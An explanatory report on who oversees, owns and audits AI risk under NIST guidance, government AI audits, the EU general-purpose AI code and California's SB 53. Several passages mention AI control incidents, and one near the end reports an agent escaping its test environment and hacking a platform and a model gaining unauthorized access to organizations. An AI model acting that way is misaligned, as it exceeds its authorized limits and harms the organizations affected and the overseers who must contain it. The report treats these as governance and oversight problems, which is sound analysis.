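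NIST's newer work addresses developers and deployers separately. In April 2026 it released a concept note for a profile that will guide critical infrastructure operators in using AI. In October, NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the US cybersecurity agency (CISA) released *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026). Its ten voluntary practices are primarily for organizations that train or test highly capable AI agents on long tasks with little human supervision.

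The October document is much closer to a frontier developer's problems than Govern 3.2 is. It deals with "control incidents", in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise the limits its operator set. The practices include preparing staff to respond, checking that the monitoring itself works, shutting down unwanted activity, verifying containment before the agent runs again, and notifying the government. These are mainly first-line and second-line tasks, and they apply during training, when there may be no product or customer yet. They cover what to do about an agent that exceeds its limits, but not who should decide whether to train it or who could overrule that decision.

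NIST also regards the division of work between companies as unfinished. Its *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), a 2 November bulletin on a workshop with more than 400 participants, lists areas for future work, including clarifying the responsibilities of model developers, deployers and users when something goes wrong.

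## How do government auditors examine who is responsible for AI?

Government auditors read what an agency has written about roles, interview the people who hold them, and check whether the work was done. In AI audits since 2022, they have found suppliers with no agreed responsibilities, an ethics panel that had never met, and AI tools missing from an agency's inventory. Some of the audited agencies build models, but none of these audits covers a frontier developer.

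### Outside the three lines

A supreme audit institution is a country's highest public auditor and usually reports to the legislature. In *Speech Ewout Irrgang, Vice-President Netherlands Court of Audit*, Irrgang (2021) describes how the Dutch court audits the ministries' annual reports every year to assess how each minister accounts for spending, operations and policy results.

A government agency can have three lines of its own. At the Australian Taxation Office (ATO), staff build and run AI models, a risk committee oversees the agency's main risks, and the internal audit program includes audits of AI. An Audit and Risk Committee gives independent advice and assurance to the Commissioner of Taxation, who heads the agency. The Australian National Audit Office (ANAO) is outside these arrangements and gives its assurance to Parliament, so it can report that the commissioner's arrangements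 are inadequate.

ISO/IEC 42001 gives internal auditors no such protection. Supreme audit institutions also publish most of their findings, while certifiers normally keep theirs confidential. But these institutions visit an agency only occasionally, often after it has made the important decisions, and the audits described below ended in recommendations that the agency itself had to carry out.

### What GAO's framework asks auditors to check

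The US Government Accountability Office (GAO) published its AI Accountability Framework in June 2021, after a forum with experts from government, industry and nonprofits. GAO groups 31 practices under four principles. Governance covers the processes for managing and overseeing AI. Data covers the quality and representativeness of the data a system uses. Performance covers whether the system's results meet the program's objectives, and monitoring covers whether the system stays reliable and relevant.

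Each practice in the GAO framework comes with questions for the organization and procedures for the auditor. In an August 2021 email to NIST, *Recent GAO AI Accountability Framework*, Mayo (2021) described the framework's intended users as federal managers who oversee AI systems and third-party auditors who assess them. The framework does not exclude developers, since its foreword also addresses organizations that build AI.

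Nine practices concern governance, six for the organization as a whole and three for individual systems. Four of the nine bear most directly on who does what:

| Practice | A question it raises | Documents to collect | People to interview |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2: roles and responsibilities | Who has which duties and delegated authority, from design to monitoring? | Organization charts, charters of governance boards, policies | Management, program managers, others involved |
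| 1.4: workforce | How does the organization know that staff have the skills their duties require? | Position descriptions, training programs, performance reviews | Management, program managers, personnel specialists |
| 1.5: stakeholder involvement | Who took part at each stage, and how did the organization use their views? | Records of their involvement, correspondence | The stakeholders themselves, such as developers, lawyers and users |
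| 1.6: risk management | Is there a plan for AI risks, and a defined risk tolerance? | Risk management plans, evaluation documents | Management, lawyers, technical experts, vendors |

Under practice 1.2, the auditor first collects the documents, then reviews whether they define the roles and whether the structure allows timely corrections. Finally, the auditor conducts interviews to check whether people at all levels understand their roles. The interviews are probably the most revealing step, because people may not know about duties that the organization chart assigns to them.

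Auditors could also learn who can stop a system by asking the question about delegated authority. But none of the questions under practice 1.2 covers whether the people who check a system are independent of those who built it. Both the practice and NIST's Govern 2.1 call for clear roles, but neither calls for those roles to be separate.

Practice 1.6 requires a risk plan specific to AI. The auditor checks whether the plan separates the risks that AI creates from those that existed before. A bank, for example, faces financial crime whether or not it uses AI, and mixing the two makes it hard to tell which risks the model has added. GAO also wants agencies that buy AI to secure contractual access to the supplier's data, models and parameters, so that someone can audit them. Participants in the forum thought that outside assessors should also receive a copy of the model or its code.

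### The European auditors' white paper

The audit institutions of Finland, Germany, the Netherlands, Norway and the United Kingdom published their own guidance in October 2020. *White Paper on Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence*, from Germany's Bundesrechnungshof, describes the guidance as the first internationally agreed white paper on auditing AI algorithms in public administration. The institutions drew on pilot audits of AI, experience with ordinary software projects, and scientific findings.

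*Auditing machine learning algorithms* is for auditors who know some quantitative methods but are not experts in machine learning. Its main part is an audit catalogue, which suggests topics to examine based on the risks and gives methods for testing them. A spreadsheet guides auditors through the audit. The catalogue's methods include tests that auditors can run themselves, whereas GAO's procedures on roles rely on documents and interviews.

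*Auditing Machine Learning Algorithms*, by Beckstrom of the Norwegian audit office, lists poor data security, institutionalized unequal treatment, and incorrect or discriminatory decisions on a mass scale among the risks that prompted this work. A model that misapplies a rule can affect every applicant, not just the people one caseworker deals with.

GAO's framework cites the white paper on two technical points. A model can treat a group badly if its training data underrepresents that group, and a model can overfit, meaning it does well in tests but badly on data it has not seen before. If developers test a model partly on its training data, the results will make their work look better than it is, which is a good reason to have someone else run or repeat the tests.

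The white paper was ahead of most government practice. *How to audit artificial intelligence models*, from the UK's National Audit Office, reports that its auditors were finding few examples of machine learning in public decisions, though they expected more.

### Nine Dutch algorithms, then 433 systems

The Netherlands Court of Audit was one of the first to audit government algorithms in practice. It began with a general study, *Understanding algorithms* (2021), and concluded that the government designed algorithms around its own interests rather than citizens'. As part of the study, the court also developed an audit framework, because the government had no set of basic requirements for algorithms. According to *Developing an Audit Framework for Algorithms*, the court tested the framework's usefulness in the same project.

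The follow-up, the Netherlands Court of Audit's *An Audit of 9 Algorithms used by the Dutch Government* (2022), applied the framework to nine algorithms at nine organizations. The auditors chose algorithms in use that had a large effect on citizens or businesses, carried a high risk of irresponsible use, or came from different areas of government. Some were simple, such as one that finds the right address for a traffic fine. Others partly automated decisions on housing benefits or on whether an applicant was medically fit to drive.

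Six of the nine algorithms failed at least one basic requirement. The auditors looked for risky algorithms, so this does not mean that two-thirds of all Dutch government algorithms would have failed.

The clearest failure to assign roles was in outsourcing. The justice ministry's migration directorate and the National Office for Identity Data had both hired others to develop and manage their algorithms without agreeing who was responsible for what. The identity office could not independently verify that its algorithm correctly assessed the quality of passport photographs. If the algorithm rejected more photographs of people with darker skin, for example, the office might not have found out. The office had also not assessed the consequences for data protection.

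The police used a system to forecast where and when incidents were likely, but did not check it for bias. Six of the nine organizations did not know which employees had access to the algorithm and its data. An auditor can find this basic gap in first-line control without understanding how the algorithm works.

The court recommended that agencies document their agreements with suppliers, monitor whether suppliers keep to them, secure their systems and check regularly for bias. The state secretary for digitisation promised to work with the organizations on the shortcomings and to inform parliament of further measures before the summer. When the Social Insurance Bank stopped using an algorithm to assess applications for personal care budgets, its staff had more manual work and received fewer warnings of possible misuse, and the court did not suggest that abandoning algorithms was the safe choice.

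Two years later the court counted AI systems across the central government. DutchNews' *Government use of AI unregulated and open to risk* (2024) reports that the government was using or had tested 433 systems. Of these, 120 were in regular use and 167 were still experiments. The government had not properly assessed the dangers of about half, and only 5% were in the public register of algorithms.

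The count is a better guide to how common missing risk assessments were, because it was not limited to nine hand-picked cases. It is less useful for judging how serious the omissions were, since the 433 include experiments as well as systems that make decisions about people's lives. Either way, outside scrutiny is harder because so few are in the register.

### The Australian tax office

The ANAO's audit of the ATO, published in February 2025, examined roles in more detail. Its auditors asked whether the agency had effective arrangements for governing AI, designing and deploying models, and monitoring them. They concentrated on the two years to June 2024, and looked closely at 14 models deployed since July 2023 and at the models that help assess claims for work-related expenses. They met officials, walked through systems, considered contributions from citizens, and read records, including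 emails. Ten people worked on the audit, which cost about A$893,000.

The Australian Taxation Office had 43 models of its own in use in May 2024, none of which made fully automated decisions. The Australian National Audit Office rated the tax office's arrangements "partly effective" on all three of the audit's questions.

The auditors found that the ATO had largely defined roles when it designed the 14 newer models, but had not clearly defined who was responsible for AI across the agency. Responsibility for models and systems was not always clear either, and the ATO had no clearly defined arrangements for who should test, review and approve a model at each stage.

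Some roles existed mainly on paper, and an auditor who collected only charters would have recorded them as evidence of oversight. One committee was supposed to "fulfil" the ATO's automation and AI strategy, but the ATO told the auditors that the committee had no formal role in it. The ATO set up a Data Ethics Review Panel in November 2021 to deal with difficult ethical questions, but the panel had not met by April 2024. The ATO's rules also required a data ethics assessment for each model, yet 74% of the models in use had no completed assessment.

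The missing assessments may also help explain why the panel had no cases. The panel dealt only with questions that other people referred to it, so it would have had little to do if those people did not look for problems.

Risk oversight was weak too. The ATO tracked two agency-wide risks related to AI, and both exceeded the level it had decided to tolerate. It rated the risk of misusing data and analytics as medium, when its target was low. Of the 17 controls on that risk, one concerned AI directly, and the ATO had too little evidence to tell whether it worked. Both risks exceeded tolerance even though the agency had a written tolerance, a named risk owner and a committee overseeing them. It expected to bring both within tolerance by the end of a strategy planned for 2029.

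The auditors also found no evidence that anyone regularly monitored the performance of the 14 newer models. The ATO planned to introduce monitoring across the agency by December 2026. It had also postponed its AI policy from 2024 to December 2025.

The ANAO made seven recommendations, including that the ATO define who is accountable for AI across the agency and for each model and system, and that it complete the missing ethics assessments. The ATO (2025) agreed to all seven and, in its formal response, called itself a leading agency in data governance. That may be true, in which case the results are more worrying for other agencies. Of the 56 Australian government bodies that reported using AI in 2023–24, only 15 had internal policies on AI assurance.

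### The US tax agency in 2026

GAO (2026), in *IRS Actions Needed to Address Skills Gaps, Information Quality, and Strategic Management*, examined AI at the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the US tax agency. Between April 2024 and March 2026, the auditors analyzed the agency's inventories of AI uses, tested the data for errors, searched for missing entries and interviewed officials. They used GAO's own AI framework as one of their criteria.

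The inventory had grown from 10 uses in August 2022 to 126 in June 2025, 77 of which were still in development. Each use had an owner in a business unit, which made that unit the first line. Several bodies oversaw individual uses, but none was responsible for managing AI investments across the agency. One result was that five business units duplicated work, with at least six AI projects for extracting data from paper tax forms, all from different vendors.

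Oversight also shrank while the use of AI grew. An AI governance team kept the inventory and reviewed the quality of its entries, which is second-line work. In early 2025 the agency suspended those reviews after staff cuts. In March, in response to changing federal guidance, it also suspended the central review of AI uses, leaving oversight to the business units that used the AI. The governance team began accepting incomplete entries because it considered partial information better than none. In February 2026 the IRS brought back central review for certain aspects of its "high-impact" uses.

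Some AI was missing from the inventory. The criminal investigation unit had several tools from contractors for gathering online information to build cases, and officials had not realized that the reporting rules covered them. Officials also said they had not known that ID.me, a company that verifies taxpayers' identities for the IRS, was using AI. Without knowing this, the agency could not have assigned anyone to oversee that AI.

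GAO and the IRS disagreed about whether to count two AI tools as one use. The IRS had listed a tool for translating computer code and a chatbot for answering questions about code together, because staff used both in the same work. GAO thought they should have separate entries, since they operate independently and each has its own benefits and risks. The dispute matters because when two tools share an entry, one can end up covered by a risk assessment done for the other.

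GAO made eight recommendations, including a plan to fill gaps in AI skills and better quality checks on the inventory. The IRS agreed with all of them. GAO also suggested ways to improve coordination, such as making a single body responsible for checking new AI uses for overlap. Its main concern here was wasted money rather than dangerous models, so the audit is better evidence about coordination than about whether anyone could stop a harmful system.

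A second audit, reported in September 2026, came closer to addressing safety. It was carried out by the Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration, a watchdog within the Treasury rather than a supreme audit institution. The inspectors found that staff checked the quality of the data behind AI systems, but that four of the five cases in one comparison had no documents on testing (Bracken, 2026, *Data documentation for IRS's AI use cases is lacking, watchdog finds*). Managers acknowledged that better records would probably improve decisions about risk, but had not made them a priority.

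The IRS agreed with the inspectors and promised to complete impact assessments for the high-impact AI it had already deployed. *IRS's AI risk management needs to be improved* (Cohn, 2026) also reports that the IRS had not yet assessed the risks of some of its AI uses.

State auditors have found similar gaps. In October 2026, a Virginia watchdog criticized the state's IT agency for unclear AI rules and a lack of guidance on risk assessment (Mirshahi, 2026, *Virginia IT agency is 'falling short' in AI oversight, state watchdog warns*).

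### Clear roles and separate roles

The audits found that the Australian ethics panel had a role but did no work, while IRS staff apparently did the work but left so little record of it that nobody outside the team could check how well they did it. Neither problem would have been visible from the agencies' policies alone, which is the best argument for auditing roles through records and interviews.

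The auditors paid less attention to whether the same people ran and oversaw AI. At the ATO, one deputy commissioner led the area that contained both the data scientists and the AI governance team. That person also owned both AI-related risks and, from November 2024, was the official accountable for the government's AI policy. At the IRS, the research and analytics unit was one of the two units most involved in AI, and it also oversaw production of the inventory that others relied on to keep track of AI.

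Such arrangements have advantages, since the people who understand the technology are close to those who govern it, and it is clear who is in charge. But they weaken effective challenge, because a governance team that finds a serious fault in a model has to take it to the same executive who is responsible for getting value from AI. The ANAO recommended clearer roles at the ATO, which the agency could achieve without moving the governance team.

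The same audit contains some evidence that separate bodies help. The ATO's executive committee discussed AI five times in two years, each time because the Audit and Risk Committee, the Risk Committee or the chief financial officer raised it. The area that ran most of the AI never put it on the agenda. Five discussions are too few to prove much, but without these other bodies the agency's leaders might have discussed AI even less.

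The agencies' replies are also weaker evidence than they seem. The ATO and the IRS accepted every recommendation, but that is easy to do on the day of publication. Only later audits can show whether the roles work, and the ATO's delays with its AI policy are a reason to wait for those audits before judging.

### How close these auditors have come to a model developer

The ATO developed its 43 models itself, so the ANAO could follow decisions from design to use and ask who approved each step. But these models do narrow jobs, such as flagging tax claims for a human to review. If one fails, the harm falls mostly on taxpayers and public revenue, which the ATO has long experience protecting.

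None of the audits described here examined a company that trains frontier models. The ATO had also approved eight publicly available generative AI tools for its staff, and the ANAO examined how the agency judged their risks, but not how the companies behind the tools had trained or tested them. This is the natural limit for a supreme audit institution, because its job is to hold the government to account rather than the government's suppliers.

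Contracts could extend that reach. With the access that GAO recommends, auditors could examine the data and parameters of a model that an agency has bought, and perhaps find the fault that the Dutch identity office could not have found itself. But an agency can ask for such access only if it knows that it is buying AI, and the IRS did not know this in the case of ID.me. A contract for a finished model also would not normally let auditors question the executives who decided to train it, or find out who could have stopped them.

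Auditors' expertise also limits what they can examine. Australia's auditor-general wrote in the ATO report that her office would continue to focus on governance while it builds the skills for more technical audits. Auditors don't need to know how a neural network works to establish that an ethics panel never met. But to judge whether a frontier developer's safety tests were good enough, they would need people who could design such tests.

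## What roles does the EU code of practice give developers of the most capable models?

Under the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, developers of the most capable models assign responsibility for overseeing, owning, monitoring and giving assurance about risk. These four responsibilities closely match those of the board and the three lines. Unlike ISO/IEC 42001 and NIST's framework, the code describes a second line under a senior executive who does not also run research or product development. But a developer can arrange its roles differently if it can justify doing so to the regulator, and the final text does less than an earlier draft to make internal auditors independent.

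### A voluntary code for meeting binding duties

Independent experts wrote the code, and the European Commission published it on 10 July 2025. The chapters on transparency and copyright apply to all providers of general-purpose AI models. The *Safety & Security Chapter*, which contains the roles, applies only to providers of models with "systemic risk".

Emergo by UL, a consultancy for medical device makers, quotes the AI Act's definition of systemic risk. Such a risk is specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose models and can spread widely through the products built on them. It also has a significant impact on the EU market, either because the models reach many people or because they could harm health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The Commission's examples, reported by ASIS International, an association of security professionals, include making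 chemical or biological weapons easier to develop and losing control of a model. The age bias in the hiring software described earlier would probably not count, because it does not depend on the most advanced capabilities.

The Act presumes a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating point operations, which are basic arithmetic steps. The experts who chaired the drafting assumed the rules would cover only about 5 to 15 companies. They warned that the threshold could cover hundreds of models within a few years unless the Commission changed it.

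The European Commission's page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) lists 21 signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety chapter. It called requirements in the other parts "profoundly detrimental to innovation", according to The Decoder's *Google agrees to sign the EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025). Kroet (2025) reported that Meta refused to sign at all, also arguing that the code restricts innovation.

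The Act's duties bind all of these companies, whether or not they signed the code. Providers of models with systemic risk must assess and mitigate those risks, and the drafters derived the code's roles from this general duty. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the duties apply from 2 August 2025 and the Commission can enforce them from 2 August 2026. The Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, have confirmed that following the code is an adequate way to demonstrate compliance, but Meta, which did not sign, has to demonstrate it another way.

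### Four responsibilities and five levels

The roles are in Commitment 8, "Systemic risk responsibility allocation". It has three measures, on responsibilities (8.1), resources (8.2) and risk culture (8.3).

Measure 8.1 has two layers. The first is what every signatory promises, which is to define the four responsibilities clearly and allocate them across five levels of the organization in a way that suits its structure. The levels are:

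- the board, or another suitable independent body
- the executives
- the operational teams
- internal assurance providers, such as internal audit, "if available"
- external assurance providers, such as third-party auditors, "if available"

The code's term for the first level is the "management body in its supervisory function". The wording is clumsy because company law differs between countries. Some companies have a separate supervisory board, while others have a single board whose members divide executive and supervisory work.

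The second layer is a more detailed arrangement that works as a safe harbor. A signatory that follows all of it, as appropriate for its models' risks, is presumed to have fulfilled Measure 8.1.

| Responsibility | Who holds it under the safe harbor | Part of the three lines model | Lighter version for smaller companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oversight | A board committee, such as a risk or audit committee, or another suitable independent body | Governing body | Mainly one board member |
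| Ownership | Executives who run research or product development, and the managers below them | First line | None |
| Support and monitoring | At least one executive who does not also run those activities | Second line | At least one executive, with no rule on other duties |
| Assurance | A party such as a chief audit executive, with an internal audit function "or equivalent" | Third line | The board periodically assesses risk management itself |

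Whether a company can use the lighter version depends on its size rather than the capability of its model. A small company with a very dangerous model could therefore claim it, although the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, might object that it was inappropriate for the risk.

### A risk executive who does not run research

The code gives a head of research or head of product as an example of a risk owner, which puts research in the first line, as Schuett's scheme does. Under ISO/IEC 42001, the "designated management" who accept a risk can be quite junior, whereas the safe harbor assigns the work to executives first, who can then assign parts of it to managers.

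The second-line executive could be a chief risk officer or a "Vice President, Safety & Security Framework". The only firm condition is that this person must not also be responsible for the core business activities that may produce systemic risk. ISO/IEC 42001 allowed the hiring-software company to give both jobs to one person, but a large developer that did so would fall outside the safe harbor.

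The code's separation of roles is also firmer than NIST's suggestion of separate managers for development and testing, who can both report to the head of research. Under the code, the separation extends up to the executive team and ends with the chief executive, who is in charge of both the head of research and the risk executive.

The risk executive's powers are less clear than her position. She supports and monitors the company's risk management and is responsible for conducting risk assessments, but Commitment 8 does not give her the power to delay a training run or the right to take a disagreement to the board. The IIA's description of the second line includes "challenge", but Measure 8.1 does not. The word appears only in Measure 8.3, as one sign of a healthy culture.

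The division of work between the two executives is also unclear. Risk owners manage the "assessment and mitigation processes", while the risk executive conducts the assessments. A head of research could therefore decide which tests a new model has to pass and have the risk executive's staff run them. If the risk executive's staff also choose the tests, she is monitoring her own work, and the board needs someone else to tell it whether the tests were good.

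Measure 4.2 of the same chapter strengthens these roles by allowing a signatory to proceed with developing, releasing or using a model only if it has determined that the systemic risks are acceptable. This includes internal use of an unreleased model, which an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate limited to one product might not cover.

But Measure 4.2 makes "Signatories" responsible for the determination, without specifying who inside the company makes it. The company also writes its own criteria for acceptable risk in its Safety and Security Framework, which describes how it manages systemic risk. The Framework needs only the approvals that the company's own procedures require. Executives could therefore set the criteria without the board, as they can under ISO/IEC 42001, but under the code they must justify their choice to the AI Office.

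### The board gets assurance, but from whom?

The code gives the board a much larger role than the general documents do. ISO/IEC 42001 assigns the board no duties, and NIST treats board committees as optional. The code's safe harbor, by contrast, assigns oversight of systemic risk to a specific committee or independent body.

Assurance also has to reach the board or another suitable independent body, which ISO/IEC 42001 does not require.

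The code is much vaguer about who provides the assurance. The provider can be a chief audit executive, a head of internal audit or "a relevant sub-committee", and the code does not specify which body the sub-committee belongs to. If the board committee that oversees risk also gave the board assurance about risk management, it would be judging arrangements it had supervised.

The safe harbor also does not require internal auditors to be independent of the executives. On a literal reading, the chief executive could hire and dismiss the head of internal audit and set her pay, as long as her conclusions went to the board. An auditor in that position may hesitate to criticize the chief executive.

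The code does define independence strictly for external evaluators. An "independent external" evaluator must have no financial, operational or management dependence on the developer and must be free from its control in reaching conclusions. However, these evaluators test models, and their tests can show that a model is dangerous but not whether the risk executive had any influence. The code requires external assurance about the company's risk management only "as appropriate".

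### Computing power as a resource

Measure 8.2 makes the board and executives oversee the allocation of resources to everyone with a risk responsibility. These resources are staff, money, computing power, and access to information and knowledge.

Computing power is the resource that a general standard would be least likely to single out. Testers have to work hard to draw out a model's most dangerous capabilities, which can take a lot of computing power, and the research teams want the same chips. A bank's risk department doesn't have to compete with the lending desk for the money the bank lends. At an AI developer, a risk team with plenty of staff but too few chips could be unable to check the research division's results.

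Access to information matters because a second line may otherwise see only what the first line shows it. The measure does not specify how much access, or how much of any other resource, is enough. Under an earlier draft, the board was to get at least all the information that the company documents for the AI Office. That minimum would have kept directors from knowing less than the regulator, but it is no longer in Commitment 8.

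### Risk culture and staff who raise concerns

Under Measure 8.3, signatories promote a healthy risk culture and take appropriate steps so that people with risk duties take "a reasoned and balanced approach". The measure gives seven examples of indicators. Some concern the company's leaders, who should explain the framework to staff and allow people to challenge decisions about systemic risk. Another, which is close to effective challenge, is that the staff who assess risks have suitable incentives and enough independence to reach an unbiased view.

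Other indicators cover how a company treats people who raise concerns. Staff say in anonymous surveys that they are comfortable raising concerns and know where to do so. The company acts on internal reports and tells workers about its whistleblower policy every year. It does not retaliate against anyone who gives the authorities work-related information about systemic risks that they have reasonable grounds to believe is true. The measure describes retaliation broadly, including demotion, legal action, bad evaluations and a hostile work environment.

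These indicators are only examples, so a signatory can rely on some and not others. The chapter leaves EU whistleblower law unchanged. The chairs considered the legal protections too limited, though, and in July 2025 they asked the AI Office to set up its own reporting channel, with anonymous communication and the same rights that national channels give. An outside channel is especially useful when the concern is about the chief executive.

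### How optional is "appropriate"?

The words "if available" apply to both kinds of assurance provider. The most likely reading is that the code requires assurance but not an internal audit function. A developer without auditors would still have to give its board some internal assurance about risk management, perhaps from a compliance officer, who would belong to the second line in the IIA's model. The developer would then be outside the safe harbor, unless it could show that the compliance officer's team was "equivalent" to internal audit.

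The code uses "appropriate" in a stronger sense than usual. Its glossary defines the word as "suitable and necessary to achieve the intended purpose" of assessing or mitigating systemic risk. According to the chapter's first recital, appropriate measures will often have to be at least state of the art.

The developer makes the first judgment, but the AI Office can disagree. A developer that leaves out a separate risk executive, for example, has to convince the AI Office, which can fine it. In certification, by contrast, the developer pays the certifier that judges it.

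Lawyers for developers have worried about the opposite problem. Latham & Watkins' *EU AI Act* (2025) warns that the code's guidelines on compliance and audit structures may conflict with companies' existing processes and divisions of responsibility. They could well do so at a company where the head of research also leads safety work. But the rule is partly meant to change such arrangements, and developers can comply without using the safe harbor.

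### From the second draft to the final text

The code at first relied openly on the three lines model. The *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (Oliver, Peukert, Samwald and colleagues, 2024) described two proposed indicators for larger companies as "in line with the Three Lines model" and cited the IIA.

| Topic | Second draft, December 2024 | Third draft, March 2025 | Final text, July 2025 |
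|---|---|---|---|
| Three lines model | Basis for two indicators | One of four documents that would be enough | Not named in Commitment 8 |
| Second line | Chief risk officer with a "sufficiently well-staffed" risk function | Executive outside research and products, with a central risk function | Same separation, but no mention of a central risk function |
| Internal audit | Reports directly to the board members who oversee risk | Independent of the executives, and follows best practice | A function "or equivalent", whose activities are "appropriate" |
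| Whistleblowers | Separate commitment | Separate commitment against retaliation | Examples of a healthy culture |

The *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (Oliver, Peukert, Samwald and colleagues, 2025) explains why the drafters changed their approach. Some stakeholders had found the second draft too prescriptive, partly because they read its indicators as compulsory, which the drafters had not intended. Others wanted to know which existing standards they could use to show compliance.

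The drafters responded by letting developers either adopt the four detailed roles or follow any one of four general documents: a section of ISO/IEC 23894, a section of ISO 31000, the Govern 2 part of NIST's framework, or the IIA's model. The second option would have made the detailed roles almost pointless, because Govern 2 does not call for separate roles. A developer could have put its head of research in charge of monitoring her own risks and still have benefited from the presumption.

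The final text has no such shortcut. Signatories "may be able to rely on international standards" only to the extent that those standards cover the chapter's provisions. Neither ISO/IEC 42001 nor Govern 2 covers the separate risk executive, so a developer could use them as evidence for only part of Measure 8.1.

The final code is stricter than the third draft about the second line but looser about the third line, internal audit. The third draft required an audit function "organisationally independent" of the executives and referred to the IIA's professional standards. The final code's safe harbor includes neither requirement.

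Developers and other stakeholders disagreed more sharply about external testing. While the second draft was in preparation, developers argued that there were too few qualified evaluators and that compulsory assessments could become a system of pre-release approval. Other stakeholders wanted mandatory external testing before deployment. As a compromise, the second draft limited the cases that needed an external assessor and let developers reject the assessor's advice if they recorded the disagreement in their report on the model. In the final version, a developer that uses no independent evaluator has to justify this to the AI Office.

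Researchers responded favorably to the final chapter but said little about roles. The chairs, who include the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, called their own work the best framework of its kind in the world, while admitting to "difficult trade-offs". CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, called the chapter the clearest statement so far of how the EU expects frontier developers to test and secure their models. The Center for AI and Digital Policy (CAIDP), which took part in the governance working group, had criticized the third draft, mainly for weakening transparency.

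### What signatories publish and what the AI Office has asked for

Each signatory's framework must describe how the company allocates responsibility for systemic risk. The AI Office gets access to the framework, but the company needs to publish only a summary, and only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or mitigate systemic risks. Companies can remove sensitive commercial information from the summary, and Measure 10.2 does not require the summary to cover roles. A signatory can therefore comply without publicly naming its risk executive or revealing whether it has internal auditors.

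METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) illustrates what a full framework could contain. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, wrote it from the perspective of a hypothetical developer and based it mainly on the code. Its section on risk responsibility follows the three measures of Commitment 8. The draft is useful to a company writing its own framework, but it is not evidence of how any signatory divides responsibility for risk.

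The AI Office's first known enforcement steps concerned incidents rather than roles. In October 2026 Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, disclosed that the office had requested information from OpenAI and Anthropic, as Euronews first reported in *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). According to Bot Mutiny's account of that story, *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), an OpenAI agent had escaped its test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and an Anthropic model had gained unauthorized access to three organizations. The companies had volunteered documents, but the AI Office considered them insufficient.

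Virkkunen listed security, external evaluation and monitoring of how models are used among the subjects of the requests. She did not mention how responsibility is allocated, though an inquiry into such an incident could easily extend to it. Investigators might ask which executive approved the test, whether anyone outside the research staff had reviewed its safeguards, and when the board found out.

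Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that it is disputed whether the Act covers these incidents at all. On 6 December 2026, the Commission was assessing the companies' replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). Formal investigations could begin that month and lead to fines of up to 3% of yearly sales.

The AI Office also chairs a taskforce of signatories, which is meant to make companies apply the code consistently. The taskforce could settle what counts as an appropriate internal audit function. Judging whether a particular risk executive has enough staff, information and computing power is harder, because it takes people who know how such work is done. When the code came out, the code's chairs urged the Commission to expand the AI Office's safety unit to 100 staff and warned that nobody there had the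 job of following developments at the frontier.

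## What roles do US laws, voluntary commitments and research frameworks ask of frontier developers?

California and New York have passed laws that require large frontier developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risk and to follow what they publish. Both states let the companies choose who oversees, owns, challenges and checks that work. The White House accord of September 2026 is voluntary but more specific. It calls for an internal checking team, an outside auditor and an independent board committee. Researchers have proposed fuller sets of roles, which no company has to adopt.

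### California makes a company follow its own plan

California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025). The enacted text, which AGORA reproduces in *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), covers anyone who trains a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the level at which the EU presumes systemic risk. Most of its duties apply only to "large" frontier developers, those that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year.

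A large developer must write, publish and comply with a "frontier AI framework" that describes how it manages catastrophic risk. Under the law, a risk is catastrophic only if the model could contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or causes more than $1 billion in damage. The model must contribute in one of a few ways, such as helping someone make a biological weapon or escaping its developer's control.

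The framework must cover ten topics, including how the company institutes "internal governance practices" to make sure it carries out the rest, and how it reviews risk assessments and safeguards when deciding whether to release a model or use it extensively internally. SB 53 does not specify who conducts the review, whether that person may also run research, or whether the board is told about the review. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an analysis written for legislators, describes the approach as "very light-touch" and notes that the bill sets no particular standards for what companies disclose.

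But whatever roles a company writes down become binding. Suppose a developer's framework gives its chief risk officer the final decision on whether safeguards are good enough for a release, and the chief executive overrules her. The company has then failed to comply with its own framework, and California's attorney general can sue for up to $1 million per violation. If the framework had promised only that "senior leadership reviews the evidence", the chief executive could have legally overruled her.

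The law therefore gives a company a reason to make vague promises, at least if it worries more about lawsuits than about its reputation. The penalty is too small to change this much. Legislators cut the maximum from $10 million to $1 million, which is less than 0.2% of yearly revenue for even the smallest company that counts as large.

A developer can also change its framework, for example to remove the risk officer's veto. It would normally have to do so publicly, because it has to publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. It may redact passages to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but it has to describe what kind of information it removed and why.

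SB 53 can also make parts of the general standards legally binding on a developer. A developer's framework must describe how the company incorporates national and international standards and industry best practices. If the framework commits the company to NIST's suggestion of separate managers for development and testing, the company must then follow that suggestion, which is otherwise optional.

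The law is stronger on internal use of models. The framework must cover it, and a large developer must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of its assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use every three months, or on another reasonable schedule the developer sets.

### Which employees can report a danger

SB 53 is much more precise about people who raise concerns than about people who make decisions. It defines "covered employees" as those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. Frontier developers may not prevent these employees from reporting certain dangers or punish them for doing so.

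A staff member who tests models for hacking ability would qualify for the new protection for reporting a danger that breaks no rule, but an engineer who works on training speed and notices that nobody ran those tests might not. California's general whistleblower law still protects the engineer if she reports a violation of SB 53. According to the committee's analysis, legislators also removed contractors from the protections, so outside experts hired to attack a company's models before release may not be covered.

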